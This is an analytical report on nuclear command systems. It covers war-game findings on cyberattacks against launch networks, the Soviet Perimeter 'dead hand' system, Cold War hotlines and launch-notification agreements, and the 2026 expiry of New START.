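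| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

The vulnerable teams did not use their nuclear weapons while they still could, though many analysts expect a state that fears for its command system to do so. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would launch at all. Every team that used nuclear weapons had an exploit, but few teams did so. With about two dozen teams in each group, the difference between 21% and 11% is only two or three teams.

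### What the vulnerable teams did instead

Many teams turned to pre-delegation or automation to make sure they could still retaliate. Schneider and colleagues report neither the number of these teams nor a comparison between groups, so the game cannot show how much the vulnerability in command systems increased the use of either option. The evidence that it had an effect comes from the teams' written plans and the players' explanations.

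One vulnerable team planned to emphasize its "dead hand orders" so that Other State would see no advantage in striking first. Another wanted to disconnect its command system and bring it to "an autonomous level". In the first, milder scenario, a team with both an exploit and a vulnerability authorized lower-level commanders to retaliate for either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell Other State that it had done so.

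Some of these plans leave unclear whether an officer or a computer would decide. "Autonomous" could describe a submarine crew acting alone, which is pre-delegation, or a machine with no crew. Both weaken central control, but only the crew could notice something odd and hold fire. The plan to retaliate for an attack on the command system is also dangerous because a software fault or severed cable might look like a successful attack, and commanders who could not reach the capital would have trouble finding out what had happened.

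Hackers who compromised a command network could also hack an automated launch computer connected to it. The computer would be a reliable substitute for human orders only if it were separate from that network, but leaders might then be unable to switch it off remotely. An automated system built in response to hacking could therefore be harder to stop than one built to survive a missile strike.

One team with a vulnerable command system planned to announce that all its nuclear sites, including submarines, could retaliate on their own authority if the enemy used nuclear weapons or if the team's state lost the war. The second condition uses the loss of central control to deter the enemy from winning a conventional war, which goes beyond protecting the ability to retaliate. Fear of losing command may therefore lead a state to build a system that it then finds useful for coercion.

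Other teams looked for safer remedies, such as patching their software or demonstrating that the command system was resilient, even though the organizers had told them that nobody knew how to fix the vulnerability. One player thought the threat encouraged a return to analog equipment.

### Why attackers found the exploit so tempting

By the second scenario, most teams that had an exploit used it. More than 30% of the teams without one also included such an attack in their plans, although they had no information suggesting that it would work. Players described hacking as covert and less escalatory than an air strike. Their most common reason for using the exploit was to limit Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons.

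In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans for counterforce campaigns. Twenty relied on hacking the command system, 19 combined hacking with other kinds of attack, and four left hacking out. Mutual vulnerability restrained teams somewhat in the first scenario, but this effect had disappeared by the second. In the first scenario, 45% of teams that had an exploit but were not vulnerable themselves used it, while teams that were also vulnerable did so about half as often.

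A state that threatens its opponent's command system can give that opponent a reason to automate nuclear launch, and it may not see the danger because hacking seems mild. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* also warns that blinding an opponent could set off an escalation involving a "dead hand" system. A promise to spare an opponent's leaders would therefore be incomplete if it still allowed hacking that cut them off from their forces.

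States could promise not to hack each other's nuclear command systems, but Schneider and colleagues point out that a state that kept this promise would have no real way to check that others were doing the same. They recommend that states build networks with many alternative routes, so that an attacker cannot be sure of disabling them. The United States can do this for its own network but not for Russia's or North Korea's. It could instead keep nuclear command systems off its list of cyber targets, but an opponent might not notice.

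The structure of the opponent's network affects the risk of nuclear use. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) argues that a network built around a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but isolated attacks can disable much of it. She expects a highly centralized nuclear network to create the strongest incentives for deliberate nuclear use. A dictator who distrusts his officers has good reason to build this kind of network.

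Schneider also thinks a state like North Korea would need only "a small nudge" about the vulnerability of its command system to use nuclear weapons preemptively. The war game's results suggest otherwise, but its two states were equally strong. A player who expects to survive a conventional war can risk waiting, while Kim Jong Un might not feel that he can. The players thought the balance of power would matter. At least 40% said they would have done more hacking if their opponent had been stronger, and at least 40% said the same about a weaker opponent.

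### Real leaders and imaginary crises

Surveys can isolate the effect of a single change in a scenario, but participants may read the scenario carelessly. When Schneider and colleagues gave the same material to war game players and survey participants, 97.5% of the players answered questions about it correctly, compared with 73% of the survey group. Rautenbach argues in *Play to prevent* that immersion in a war game makes players behave more like real decision-makers. War games also show how players reach a decision, which is as important as the decision itself, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks. But participants in both kinds of study know that their choices cannot cause a real nuclear war.

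The participants were also mostly Western. Everyone in the Estonia experiments was British, and 71% of the war game players were American. The rest came from more than 30 countries, but none was from Russia, China or North Korea. Research on AI in military decisions has a similar limitation. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed only officers attending American war colleges about their trust in AI for strategic decisions.

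How players made decisions may matter as much as their nationality. The war game gave each team a cabinet that could restrain its leader, and one player reported that teammates had "overruled and impeached" a head of state who wanted to use nuclear weapons. North Korean officials are unlikely to do that to Kim. The game may therefore understate how readily a dictator would use nuclear weapons. It may also miss the effect of his distrust of his own officers.

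### Testing whether restraint reduces automation

No published experiment appears to have tested whether restraint by a stronger power makes a weaker one less likely to automate nuclear launch. In *Preemptive strike*, one of the closest studies, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) found that the mere possibility of attack led a significant share of participants to strike first, even though neither side had any incentive to attack. This suggests that removing a threat could make an opponent with no aggressive aims less likely to strike first.

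Abbink (2019) let players buy weapons and allowed the better-armed player to launch a strike that removed the other's ability to hit back. A balance of power helped keep the peace, which supports leaving an opponent's deterrent intact. But deterrence was stronger when players could not see each other's weapons, so openness about forces may not always increase stability.

Research on reassurance has often focused on friendly audiences. Peace Research Center Prague's *How did the U.S. reassure the public during the Russo-Ukrainian war?* describes a survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries, including American allies and partners. The researchers argue that American restraint may build more confidence than shows of force. This is useful for reassuring people in Poland or Japan, but Russian generals may see the same restraint differently.

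A direct test could reverse the roles in the hacking game. Each team would lead a weaker state with 20 missile launchers and a capital within a few minutes' flight of the enemy's weapons. The organizers would randomly assign teams to one of four conditions:

- The stronger state changes nothing.
- It promises not to attack the weaker state's leaders or command system.
- It visibly moves its fastest weapons farther away.
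- It makes the promise and moves the weapons.

Separating the promise from the withdrawal matters because opponents may believe only one of them. *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Michelini and Narang, 2024) examines the same problem in how adversaries perceive promises not to use nuclear weapons first.

Teams would choose between waiting for the leader's order, pre-delegation, semi-automatic retaliation and automated launch. Each option would have a stated chance of launching by mistake, so that players would see the risk of automation. The organizers would also ask players for the highest added risk of a mistaken launch they would accept in order to automate. The inequality in the theory section gives this limit, and the experiment would show whether the limit falls when the stronger state shows restraint.

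Half the teams in each condition should also have the goal of seizing a neighbor's territory. If restraint reduced automation only among the teams without that goal, this would be much better evidence than the Estonia experiments can provide that reassurance does not remove the coercive motive for automating.

The test would have to be large. Suppose 40% of teams automated when the stronger power showed no restraint and 20% did when it showed restraint. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 80 teams in each condition, or more than 300 in all. Comparing teams with and without territorial ambitions would require still more teams. Schneider and colleagues had 115. A survey could measure the average effect for less money, and a smaller set of games could explore the reasons for it.

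Retired Pakistani officials would be better players than American students, because Pakistan has had to protect its nuclear weapons from a stronger neighbor. Recruiting them looks feasible, since Indian and Pakistani experts have already played the first scenario of the hacking game at a meeting in Thailand.

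## The Soviet case: fear of decapitation and the Perimeter system

Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, after a decade in which senior Soviet officers feared an American first strike. It is the only semi-automatic retaliation system that outsiders know much about, so it is the only real case for studying whether a threat to leaders pushed a state toward automation. The evidence is thin because Russia has published almost nothing about the system, and most public accounts are based on what a handful of Soviet officers and engineers told Americans after the Cold War.

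### American missiles and Soviet leaders

President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 in July 1980 to try to give presidents more choices in a nuclear war than one all-out strike, according to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012). The text was secret, but the American press soon reported on it. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a collection of interviews with Cold War planners prepared for the Pentagon, note that press accounts suggested the directive included early attacks on Soviet leaders and their command network.

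NATO began deploying the Pershing II, an accurate and mobile nuclear missile, in West Germany at the end of 1983. Vitalii Kataev, who worked in the defense department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, told Hines's team that the Pershing II could not reach most Soviet missiles. He concluded that its only possible targets were the leaders in Moscow.

The Pershing II may not have been able to reach Moscow either. The CIA's *Answer on Pershing II* gives its range as 1,800 kilometers, and Moscow is about 2,000 kilometers from the German bases. But Soviet officials knew the contractor had originally claimed 2,500 kilometers, and anyone responsible for protecting the Kremlin would have planned for the larger figure.

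Estimates of the warning time also differed. The CIA note gives 8 to 10 minutes from when radars on the Soviet border could first detect the missile. Thompson (2009) reports in the *Wired* article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* that Kremlin planners assumed 10 to 15 minutes.

General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Hines and colleagues that Soviet satellites would detect missiles launched from US territory about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm the attack about 14 minutes before impact. An order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. Soviet leaders therefore had nearly 13 minutes to decide after confirmation, on top of 16 minutes of preliminary warning.

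The CIA's figures imply that Soviet leaders would have had about seven to nine minutes to decide how to respond to a Pershing II, probably with no preliminary warning. Soviet satellites watched for launches from the United States and parts of the oceans, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book by the Russian arms expert Pavel Podvig. Without a satellite alert, the warning system could also require radars to track a missile for longer before confirming an attack.

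If Kataev was right about the range, most Soviet missiles would have survived a Pershing attack, but the people who could order their launch might not have. Automated retaliation helps most in that situation.

Soviet alarm went well beyond one missile. In 1981 the KGB began Operation RYAN, in which its officers abroad looked for signs of a coming nuclear attack. In September 1982 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov compared the situation to 1941, the year Germany invaded. Kataev recalled that his department treated the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. When a NATO exercise began in November 1983, the General Staff secretly raised the readiness of some missile forces, as General Viktor Yesin recounts in Flashback Television's *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse*.

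According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, almost all the Soviet interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. Night shifts and secret alerts are consistent with real fear, although retired officers have reasons to remember their side as frightened rather than aggressive. Thompson finds no sign in Reagan's diaries and letters that he was planning an attack.

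### From the switch to the command rockets

The first detailed public account came from Bruce Blair, an American analyst who had once been a launch officer for Minuteman missiles. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details. Thompson's later account and that of David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes, differ from Blair's on some points. Together they describe the following sequence:

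1. The leadership switches the system on in a crisis. In Blair's version, the General Staff does this by sending a radio bunker part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, using signs such as ground tremors, radiation and air pressure.
3. If the sensors register an explosion, the equipment checks whether any link to the General Staff still works. If one does, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down.
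4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to the officers on duty in a deep concrete bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. If those officers decide to fire, command rockets take off from hardened silos. For 20 to 50 minutes they fly over the missile fields and broadcast launch codes to whatever has survived.

The Soviet Union rehearsed this on November 13, 1984. A message from a simulated war room in Leningrad activated the radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to an SS-18, a large intercontinental missile, which then flew from Kazakhstan to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, which came 40 minutes apart and at first looked like a routine test.

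Once the leader had turned the switch, the bunker crew was the last human check. According to both Blair and Podvig's book, missiles in silos could launch on the rocket's signal without any action by their own crews. The bunker might hold a minister sent there during the crisis or, as Thompson points out, a 25-year-old junior officer trained to follow checklists. Thompson asked Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build Perimeter, what he would have done there. Yarynich answered that he could not say whether he would push the button.

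### The automatic version

The most specific evidence that the Soviet Union considered automated launch and rejected it comes from a single interview. In September 1993 Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed a trigger connecting the sensors directly to the command rockets, for use if the leaders were dead or out of contact. The director of his institute and the Central Committee secretary for military industry both approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, apparently after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984, and it was never built.

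Podvig's book gives a reason for the decision, but the interview record does not. In the original plan, the leader could activate Perimeter at the first sign of an attack, and the rockets would launch by themselves unless a stop order arrived within a set time. The decision to deploy the system took into account the chance that nobody could stop the countdown. A leader might learn that the alarm was false and still be unable to get the stop order through. Yarynich told Thompson that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs before 1985.

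Other witnesses described a system that needed no human operator. Korobushin did so in December 1992, as did Kataev in an interview that the blogger Rijmenants (2010) summarizes.

| Witness | Position | Must a person act after activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff, Strategic Rocket Forces | No, the sensors trigger the launch |
| Kataev | Central Committee defense official | No, the sensors trigger the launch |
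| Blair's interviewees | Designers and operators | Yes, but a small team only carries out mechanical steps |
| Surikov | Designer of the automatic trigger | Apparently yes, since nobody built his trigger |
| Yarynich | Colonel who worked on Perimeter | Yes, and the crew can decline |

Korobushin's testimony is the hardest to explain, because Surikov named him as the man who talked Akhromeev out of the automatic trigger. Korobushin may have been describing the design rather than the finished system, or he may have wanted an American visitor to believe that decapitation would fail. The record of his interview is a summary based on notes, so it could also omit a qualification he made.

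Surikov and Yarynich are more convincing because both said that the high command rejected automatic designs, and an engineer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own work. But the accounts that describe a human crew are not independent. According to Podvig's book, there is "almost no information" about Russia's command system. The book relies heavily on Blair and Yarynich, and Thompson interviewed both men. In 1993 some American intelligence analysts thought the system probably did not exist, though it might, according to a New York Times report in the Roanoke Times (1993).

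If Surikov's date is right, Akhromeev rejected automated launch less than two years after the Pershings began to arrive, when Soviet fear of decapitation was probably near its height. Officers who believed the United States might really attack still thought a machine they might not be able to stop was too dangerous. This fits the earlier point that automation looks much worse once a state considers all the consequences of a mistaken launch.

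### Did fear of decapitation cause it?

The project began before Carter's directive and the Pershing II, though they may have sped up the work or made it easier to justify. Blair dates the design to the 1970s, and Korobushin said that the Soviet Union developed a system for ordering missile launches in 1977, three years before the directive and six before the Pershings. A broader fear of an American first strike fits the dates better as the original motive, since Korobushin said he had firmly believed in that danger throughout the mid-1970s.

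Institutional momentum is one rival explanation. Soviet engineers may have built Perimeter partly because the Americans had something similar. Korobushin called the 1977 system a better version of American flying command posts, which he believed used a recording of the president's voice to activate launch commands. The United States also had command rockets. According to Surikov, the engineers and the party official responsible for the arms industry wanted the most automated version, but the military stopped them. Momentum can explain why a staffed and funded project keeps going, but it does less to explain the original demand for a way to retaliate after the leaders were dead.

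The American case also shows that a threat to leaders does not always lead to automation. Soviet submarines could threaten Washington with very little warning. The United States kept crews in the air with authority to launch a retaliatory strike, and it pre-delegated launch authority to senior commanders. Both countries wanted to be able to retaliate even if their leaders were killed, so something else must explain why the Soviet Union relied so much more on sensors and rules.

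Distrust of officers is a plausible answer. In *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, Blair calls tight central control a core value of Russian political and military culture. The controls applied even to the leader. According to Podvig's book, the system would not transmit a launch order unless the early-warning network had reported an attack, so a leader who wanted to strike first needed the defense minister to join in ordering a false report.

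American-style pre-delegation would have given several Soviet generals standing power to start a nuclear war. Perimeter gave that power to one crew, and only after the leader had switched it on, the sensors had registered explosions and the links to Moscow had failed. But a regime driven mainly by distrust would have preferred Surikov's trigger, which needed no crew. Distrust probably helped determine what kind of system the Soviet Union built, not whether it built one.

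Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders by letting them wait out an ambiguous warning. Explosions are much easier to confirm than distant launches.

Soviet secrecy lends this some support. If the system was meant to deter Americans, they should have known about it, yet Moscow did not tell even Yuli Kvitsinsky, its own lead arms negotiator. Thompson notes that fear of the United States finding a way to disable Perimeter could also explain the secrecy.

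Most of the other testimony suggests a preference for launching quickly. Korobushin said that the command system he oversaw was meant mainly to launch as soon as it detected an attack. Surikov said that knowledgeable officials preferred to strike first because they doubted that Soviet forces could survive a first strike and respond. Perimeter may have made waiting more acceptable, but none of these witnesses described a crisis in which a leader switched it on and waited. Yarynich had also spent years working on the system, which gave him a personal reason to see it as a safeguard.

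The wish to let leaders wait comes partly from the fear of decapitation, because a leader who did not expect to die within minutes could wait without Perimeter.

Fear of losing the leadership was therefore probably necessary for Perimeter, since it best explains a system designed to work after the leaders are dead. The American choice shows that this fear was not sufficient, and it did not lead the Soviet Union to fully automate launch.

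### What happened when the threat eased

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, including the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20. Each side sent inspectors to confirm the destruction. Few concessions could have been better for a government worried about decapitation, because the treaty eliminated the Pershing II, which Kataev thought was meant for the Soviet leadership.

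Mentzer reports widespread agreement that putting Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe was crucial in getting Moscow to negotiate. If so, NATO first created a threat and then traded it for the removal of the SS-20s. But an opponent has several years before such a trade to build countermeasures, which the treaty may not cover. Perimeter had been on duty for two years when the INF Treaty was signed, and the treaty did not require Moscow to switch it off.

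The treaty did ban some of Perimeter's command rockets, which were modified SS-20s. Moscow could have let that part of the system lapse, but it replaced them with modified SS-25s, intercontinental missiles that the treaty allowed. The modified SS-25s were in use when Podvig's book described the system.

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and overseas bases and take its bombers off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev responded the next month with similar withdrawals and took about 500 land-based missiles off alert. Neither leader waited for a treaty, so the withdrawals and alert changes were costly signals of a kind. But a failed coup that August had made both governments worry about who controlled Soviet weapons, and Gorbachev might have acted even without an American offer. The exchange left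 Perimeter in place, and two years later Blair wrote that Russia was lavishing resources on modernizing it.

Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin made a much easier gesture in 1994, when they pledged to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. Feiveson (2000), in *How to lengthen the nuclear fuse*, calls the pledge symbolic because the missiles kept their wartime targets in computer memory. Neither country could check which targets were stored in the other's computers.

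A year later, on January 25, 1995, technicians at radar stations across northern Russia saw a rocket rising off the coast of Norway (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, 1997). The rocket was carrying scientific instruments, but the alarm reached Yeltsin before the Russians recognized that it was harmless, and detargeting had not given him any more time to decide.

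Perimeter outlasted all of this. In 2009 Podvig described it to Thompson as "just another cog in the machine". In 2018 Yesin told the Russian weekly *Zvezda* that it "is functioning, and it is even improved", according to a translation on the blog Russian Defense Policy. He admitted that it could fire only the missiles that survived a first strike and complained that Russia had no effective answer to American medium-range missiles in Europe. The United States had just announced that it would leave the INF Treaty, accusing Russia of violating it, and left in 2019. In 2020 Vladimir Putin urged officials to keep upgrading Russia's nuclear command systems however modern they already were, according to The Moscow Times (2020).

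These statements are weak evidence of what the system can do now, since a retired general who wants to deter attackers will say it works. Such statements can also serve as threats. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, invoked the "dead hand" in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who then said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

No public evidence suggests that easing the threat led Moscow to dismantle Perimeter. This does not prove reassurance useless, because the threat never disappeared. Missiles from American submarines could still reach Moscow quickly after the Pershings were gone, and they kept getting more accurate. Blair also expected domestic politics, especially civil-military relations, to make such systems hard to dismantle in both countries. A government that dismantled its system would also have to rebuild it if relations worsened, as they later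 did. Russian officials who wanted to keep Perimeter in the 1990s could now cite the end of the INF Treaty as proof that they were right.

Outside powers therefore probably have more influence before a system goes on duty than afterwards. In 1984 Soviet engineers and generals still disagreed about how far to automate, and a less frightening opponent might have strengthened the side that wanted less automation. The United States could not take part in that argument because it did not know about it. Once a system exists, a more realistic aim is to keep it switched off and its crew in place. In a crisis, Washington can do most to keep it off by avoiding sudden moves against Russia's leaders or their communications, and by using hotlines and launch notices to clear up false alarms.

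## The record of hotlines and risk-reduction agreements with Russia

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message in which Nikita Khrushchev proposed a settlement. Over the next four decades, the two governments set up faster ways to explain themselves to each other. These measures require much smaller concessions than limits on counterforce or missile defense, because neither side has to give up a weapon. But they leave in place the weapons that make Russian leaders nervous, so at best they make it less likely that a nervous leader launches by mistake.

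### Five arrangements and the errors they address

The hotline opened in August 1963. It carried typed text rather than speech, and each side wrote in its own language and left the translation to the other. Text is slower than speech, but it gives leaders time to think and makes interpreting errors less likely. Satellite links later replaced the original cable, and the two governments added fax and then email. A leader can use the hotline to explain what his forces are doing before the other side misinterprets it.

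In the accidents agreement of 1971, each side promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorized event that might cause a nuclear explosion and a risk of war. Each also promised to report unidentified objects on its warning screens, or signs of interference with its warning systems, if they created a risk of war.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange messages in standard formats. The centers handle routine messages under arms control treaties, such as notice of an inspection. Because their staff use the link constantly, they should notice any fault in it long before a crisis.

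The 1988 launch-notification agreement gave the centers one of their most useful jobs, passing on notices of missile launches. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. A radar crew that has the notice is less likely to mistake a test for an attack.

These arrangements do little about false alarms, because a country that has launched nothing has no notice to send and no reason to call. In June 2000, Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to build a joint center in Moscow where American and Russian officers would compare data from both countries' warning systems. If one country's satellites showed an attack and the other's showed nothing, the officers would see the discrepancy at once. The idea was practical enough, since Russian officers had worked beside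 Americans at a temporary center in Colorado over the previous New Year, in case the "millennium bug" disrupted warning computers. But the two governments argued over taxes and legal liability, relations worsened, and the Moscow center never opened.

### The hotline in two wars

Soviet and American leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. On June 8, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. American carriers launched aircraft to help it while Soviet warships were shadowing the fleet, and Soviet commanders could have thought the United States was intervening in the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the planes were going and why. This is probably the clearest case of the hotline working as its designers intended.

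The hotline carried threats as well as explanations. Two days later Premier Alexei Kosygin used it to warn that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria. Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

During the war of October 1973, Leonid Brezhnev and Richard Nixon exchanged hotline messages about ceasefire violations. The next evening Brezhnev warned, through his ambassador, that he might send troops to Egypt unilaterally. Before replying, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including its nuclear forces, and did not explain the move to Moscow. The hotline was available throughout, but American officials had no reason to use it to reassure Soviet leaders, because they wanted them to notice the alert and worry about it.

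### A notice that did not reach the radar crews

Norway notified Russia and other countries weeks before it launched a scientific rocket in January 1995. The notice reached the Russian foreign ministry, but nobody passed it to the radar crews. The launch set off an alarm, and Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Outsiders still do not know how seriously he took the possibility of an attack.

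The 1988 agreement would not have prevented this, because it covers only American and Russian strategic missiles. Norway had to rely on ordinary diplomatic correspondence, which many people have to pass along. If a notice needs four handoffs and each succeeds 95% of the time, it reaches the radar crew only 81% of the time. A direct link between duty officers removes some handoffs, though someone still has to tell the radar stations.

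### Judging a measure whose successes are invisible

When a launch notice works, a radar crew sees a missile, checks a list and does nothing. Histories leave out such events, so the record overrepresents failures such as the 1995 alarm, and a simple count of successes and failures would be misleading.

Statistics also provide little evidence about whether launch notifications made a difference. If the two countries have notified each other of 600 launches since 1988 and none caused a serious alarm, the true rate of serious alarms is probably below about 0.5%. But both countries also flew hundreds of missile tests before 1988, and none of those started a war, so the absence of war since then cannot show that the notifications helped. Comparing the number of alarms before and after 1988 might, but governments keep most of that information secret.

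A more useful test is to ask, in each case, what the recipient would have believed without the message. By that test, the *Liberty* message made a real difference, but the 1973 messages did little to prevent the most dangerous moment of the crisis.

The known false alarms are more discouraging. Faulty computer equipment produced false American warnings in 1980, and sunlight caused a Soviet satellite to report missile launches in 1983. No public record appears to show either side using the hotline to resolve these alarms or the 1979 alarm caused by the training tape. Officers checked other sensors or decided that the warning made no sense. A call would have meant admitting that the warning system might be broken. A denial from the other side would also have been weak evidence, because a government that had just launched a surprise attack would deny it too. In Kydd's terms, a denial is not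 a costly signal. Shared sensor data would be harder to fake, so the failure of the Moscow center is the most regrettable part of this record.

### When a person can still act on the call

A nuclear missile cannot be called back after launch, so a hotline message helps only while someone can still stop the order. By Korobushin's account, Soviet leaders had nearly 13 minutes to decide after radar confirmed an intercontinental attack. If writing, sending and translating a message takes five minutes, one question and its answer would take ten of those minutes. An attack with a missile like the Pershing II would leave no time for an answer.

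The hotline is most useful in the hours or days before a leader activates a system like Perimeter. A call could persuade a Russian leader not to switch Perimeter on, or to switch it off again. But once explosions have cut the bunker crew off from Moscow, the people at the Russian end of the hotline are probably dead, and nobody has arranged for the White House to call the bunker. A fully automated system would be worse, because there would be no crew to call.

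Measures also differ in how they affect the incentive to automate. The nervous state in the theory section would automate if doing so added no more than one percentage point to its yearly risk of a mistaken launch. Suppose, with invented figures, that this risk is 0.3% with people in charge and 1.2% with the machine. The machine adds 0.9 points, so the state automates. If a hotline helps people avoid two-thirds of their mistakes, the risk with people in charge drops to 0.1%, while the machine's stays at 1.2%. The machine would now add 1.1 points, so the state keeps people in charge.

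Launch notices favor human control less than a telephone does, because an operator can also enter them into a computer. If notices halve the mistakes of both people and machine, the risk of a mistaken launch falls to 0.15% with people and 0.6% with the machine, so the machine adds only 0.45 points. A calmer state, willing to accept only half a point of added risk, would then automate when it otherwise would not, and its risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.6%. The real effect is probably small, since missile tests are only one source of false alarms, and notices are still well worth having.

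Extra decision time reduces the advantage of a faster machine. The nervous state estimated its chance of retaliating at 40% under human orders and 90% with a machine. Raising the 40% to 65% with a few more minutes would halve both the machine's advantage and the added risk the state would accept. More time wouldn't help a leader who expects to die without any warning, but a leader with ten minutes instead of five might reach a shelter.

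### Proposals for longer decisions

Andreasen, in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Use by Increasing Leadership Decision Time*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, urged the Biden administration to take five steps:

- revive talks on crisis management, with military commanders taking part
- review the safeguards in American nuclear command, and press other nuclear states to review their own
- agree not to launch cyberattacks on nuclear command or early-warning systems
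- take all nuclear weapons off prompt-launch status within a decade, starting with American and Russian missiles in silos
- restore the ban on American and Russian land-based intermediate-range missiles in Europe

Only some of these measures would give Russian leaders more time. Taking American silo missiles off prompt launch would mainly remove pressure on the American president, although it would also make a sudden American attack smaller. The missile ban would help Moscow more, because it would keep out weapons that could arrive within minutes. Andreasen also suggests that both countries could keep their missile submarines at or beyond the edge of their missiles' range. That might lengthen a missile's flight from ten minutes to nearly half an hour, but neither side could easily verify that the other was doing so.

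The internal "failsafe" reviews are the easiest step to take, because a government can examine its own command system without having to trust another government. The reviews would look for ways that hackers, accidents or unauthorized people could cause a launch, and for ways to give leaders more warning. Congress ordered such a review in the defense act for 2022. A Russian review could reduce the danger from Perimeter even if Moscow never published it. Some possible remedies carry their own risks. Andreasen wants the American review to consider devices that could destroy a missile after launch, but an enemy who stole the codes could destroy missiles launched in a real retaliation.

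The main objection to delay is that it may weaken deterrence. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) studied the problem at Congress's request in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon. They argue that an enemy is less likely to use nuclear weapons if the United States can respond promptly. A president might want to fire quickly to discourage further attacks after an enemy's first nuclear strike, to destroy enemy weapons before they launch, or to use American forces before losing them. They therefore advise keeping the option to fire quickly, but training the president's advisers, improving warning, and protecting American forces and communications so that a president feels less need to hurry.

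Chambers and colleagues give sound advice on protection, but it undercuts part of their objection. They call American forces highly survivable and think it unlikely that a president would have to fire before losing them. If the aim is to discourage further attacks, the president may have hours or days to decide. Speed is most clearly necessary for destroying enemy weapons before they launch. Against Russia, such a strike would prevent little of the damage, and it is exactly what Russian planners fear. Delay would be a greater disadvantage against a small arsenal such as North Korea's.

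A better argument for keeping missiles ready is that a crisis could set off a race to restore them to alert, leaving the slower side exposed. Forces that can survive an attack reduce that danger, which is a reason to protect them before lowering their readiness.

### Why New START lapsed

The New START treaty allowed one five-year extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's numerical limits for a year after it expired. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, the proposal was partly meant to leave time to negotiate a replacement. Donald Trump rejected the proposal on February 5, 2026, the day the treaty expired.

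Trump called the treaty badly negotiated, said that Russia was grossly violating it, and wanted a new and better one. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a disarmament conference the next day that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", as Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters. He complained that China's arsenal was growing quickly, that many Russian weapons fell outside the treaty, and that the old limits kept the United States from meeting its commitments to allies. Mark Schneider (2026) adds in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, written for NIPP, that Putin did not offer to restore inspections. The United States had inspected no Russian sites since March 2020, first because of the pandemic and then because Russia refused.

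In its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026), the Russian Foreign Ministry blames Washington. It cites hostile American policy and American missile defenses as reasons for suspending the treaty in 2023, and complains that Washington never formally answered Putin's offer. The ministry concludes that neither country has obligations under the treaty any longer, although Russian officials have also said they would respect its central limits as long as the United States did.

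*New START Expiry* (2026), a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute in London, argues that the United States now wants enough forces to deter Russia and China together, while each of them compares the whole American force with its own. It adds that Russia worries about American conventional missiles and missile defenses. If this is right, a new treaty will be hard to negotiate even if both presidents want one.

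### What still works in late 2026

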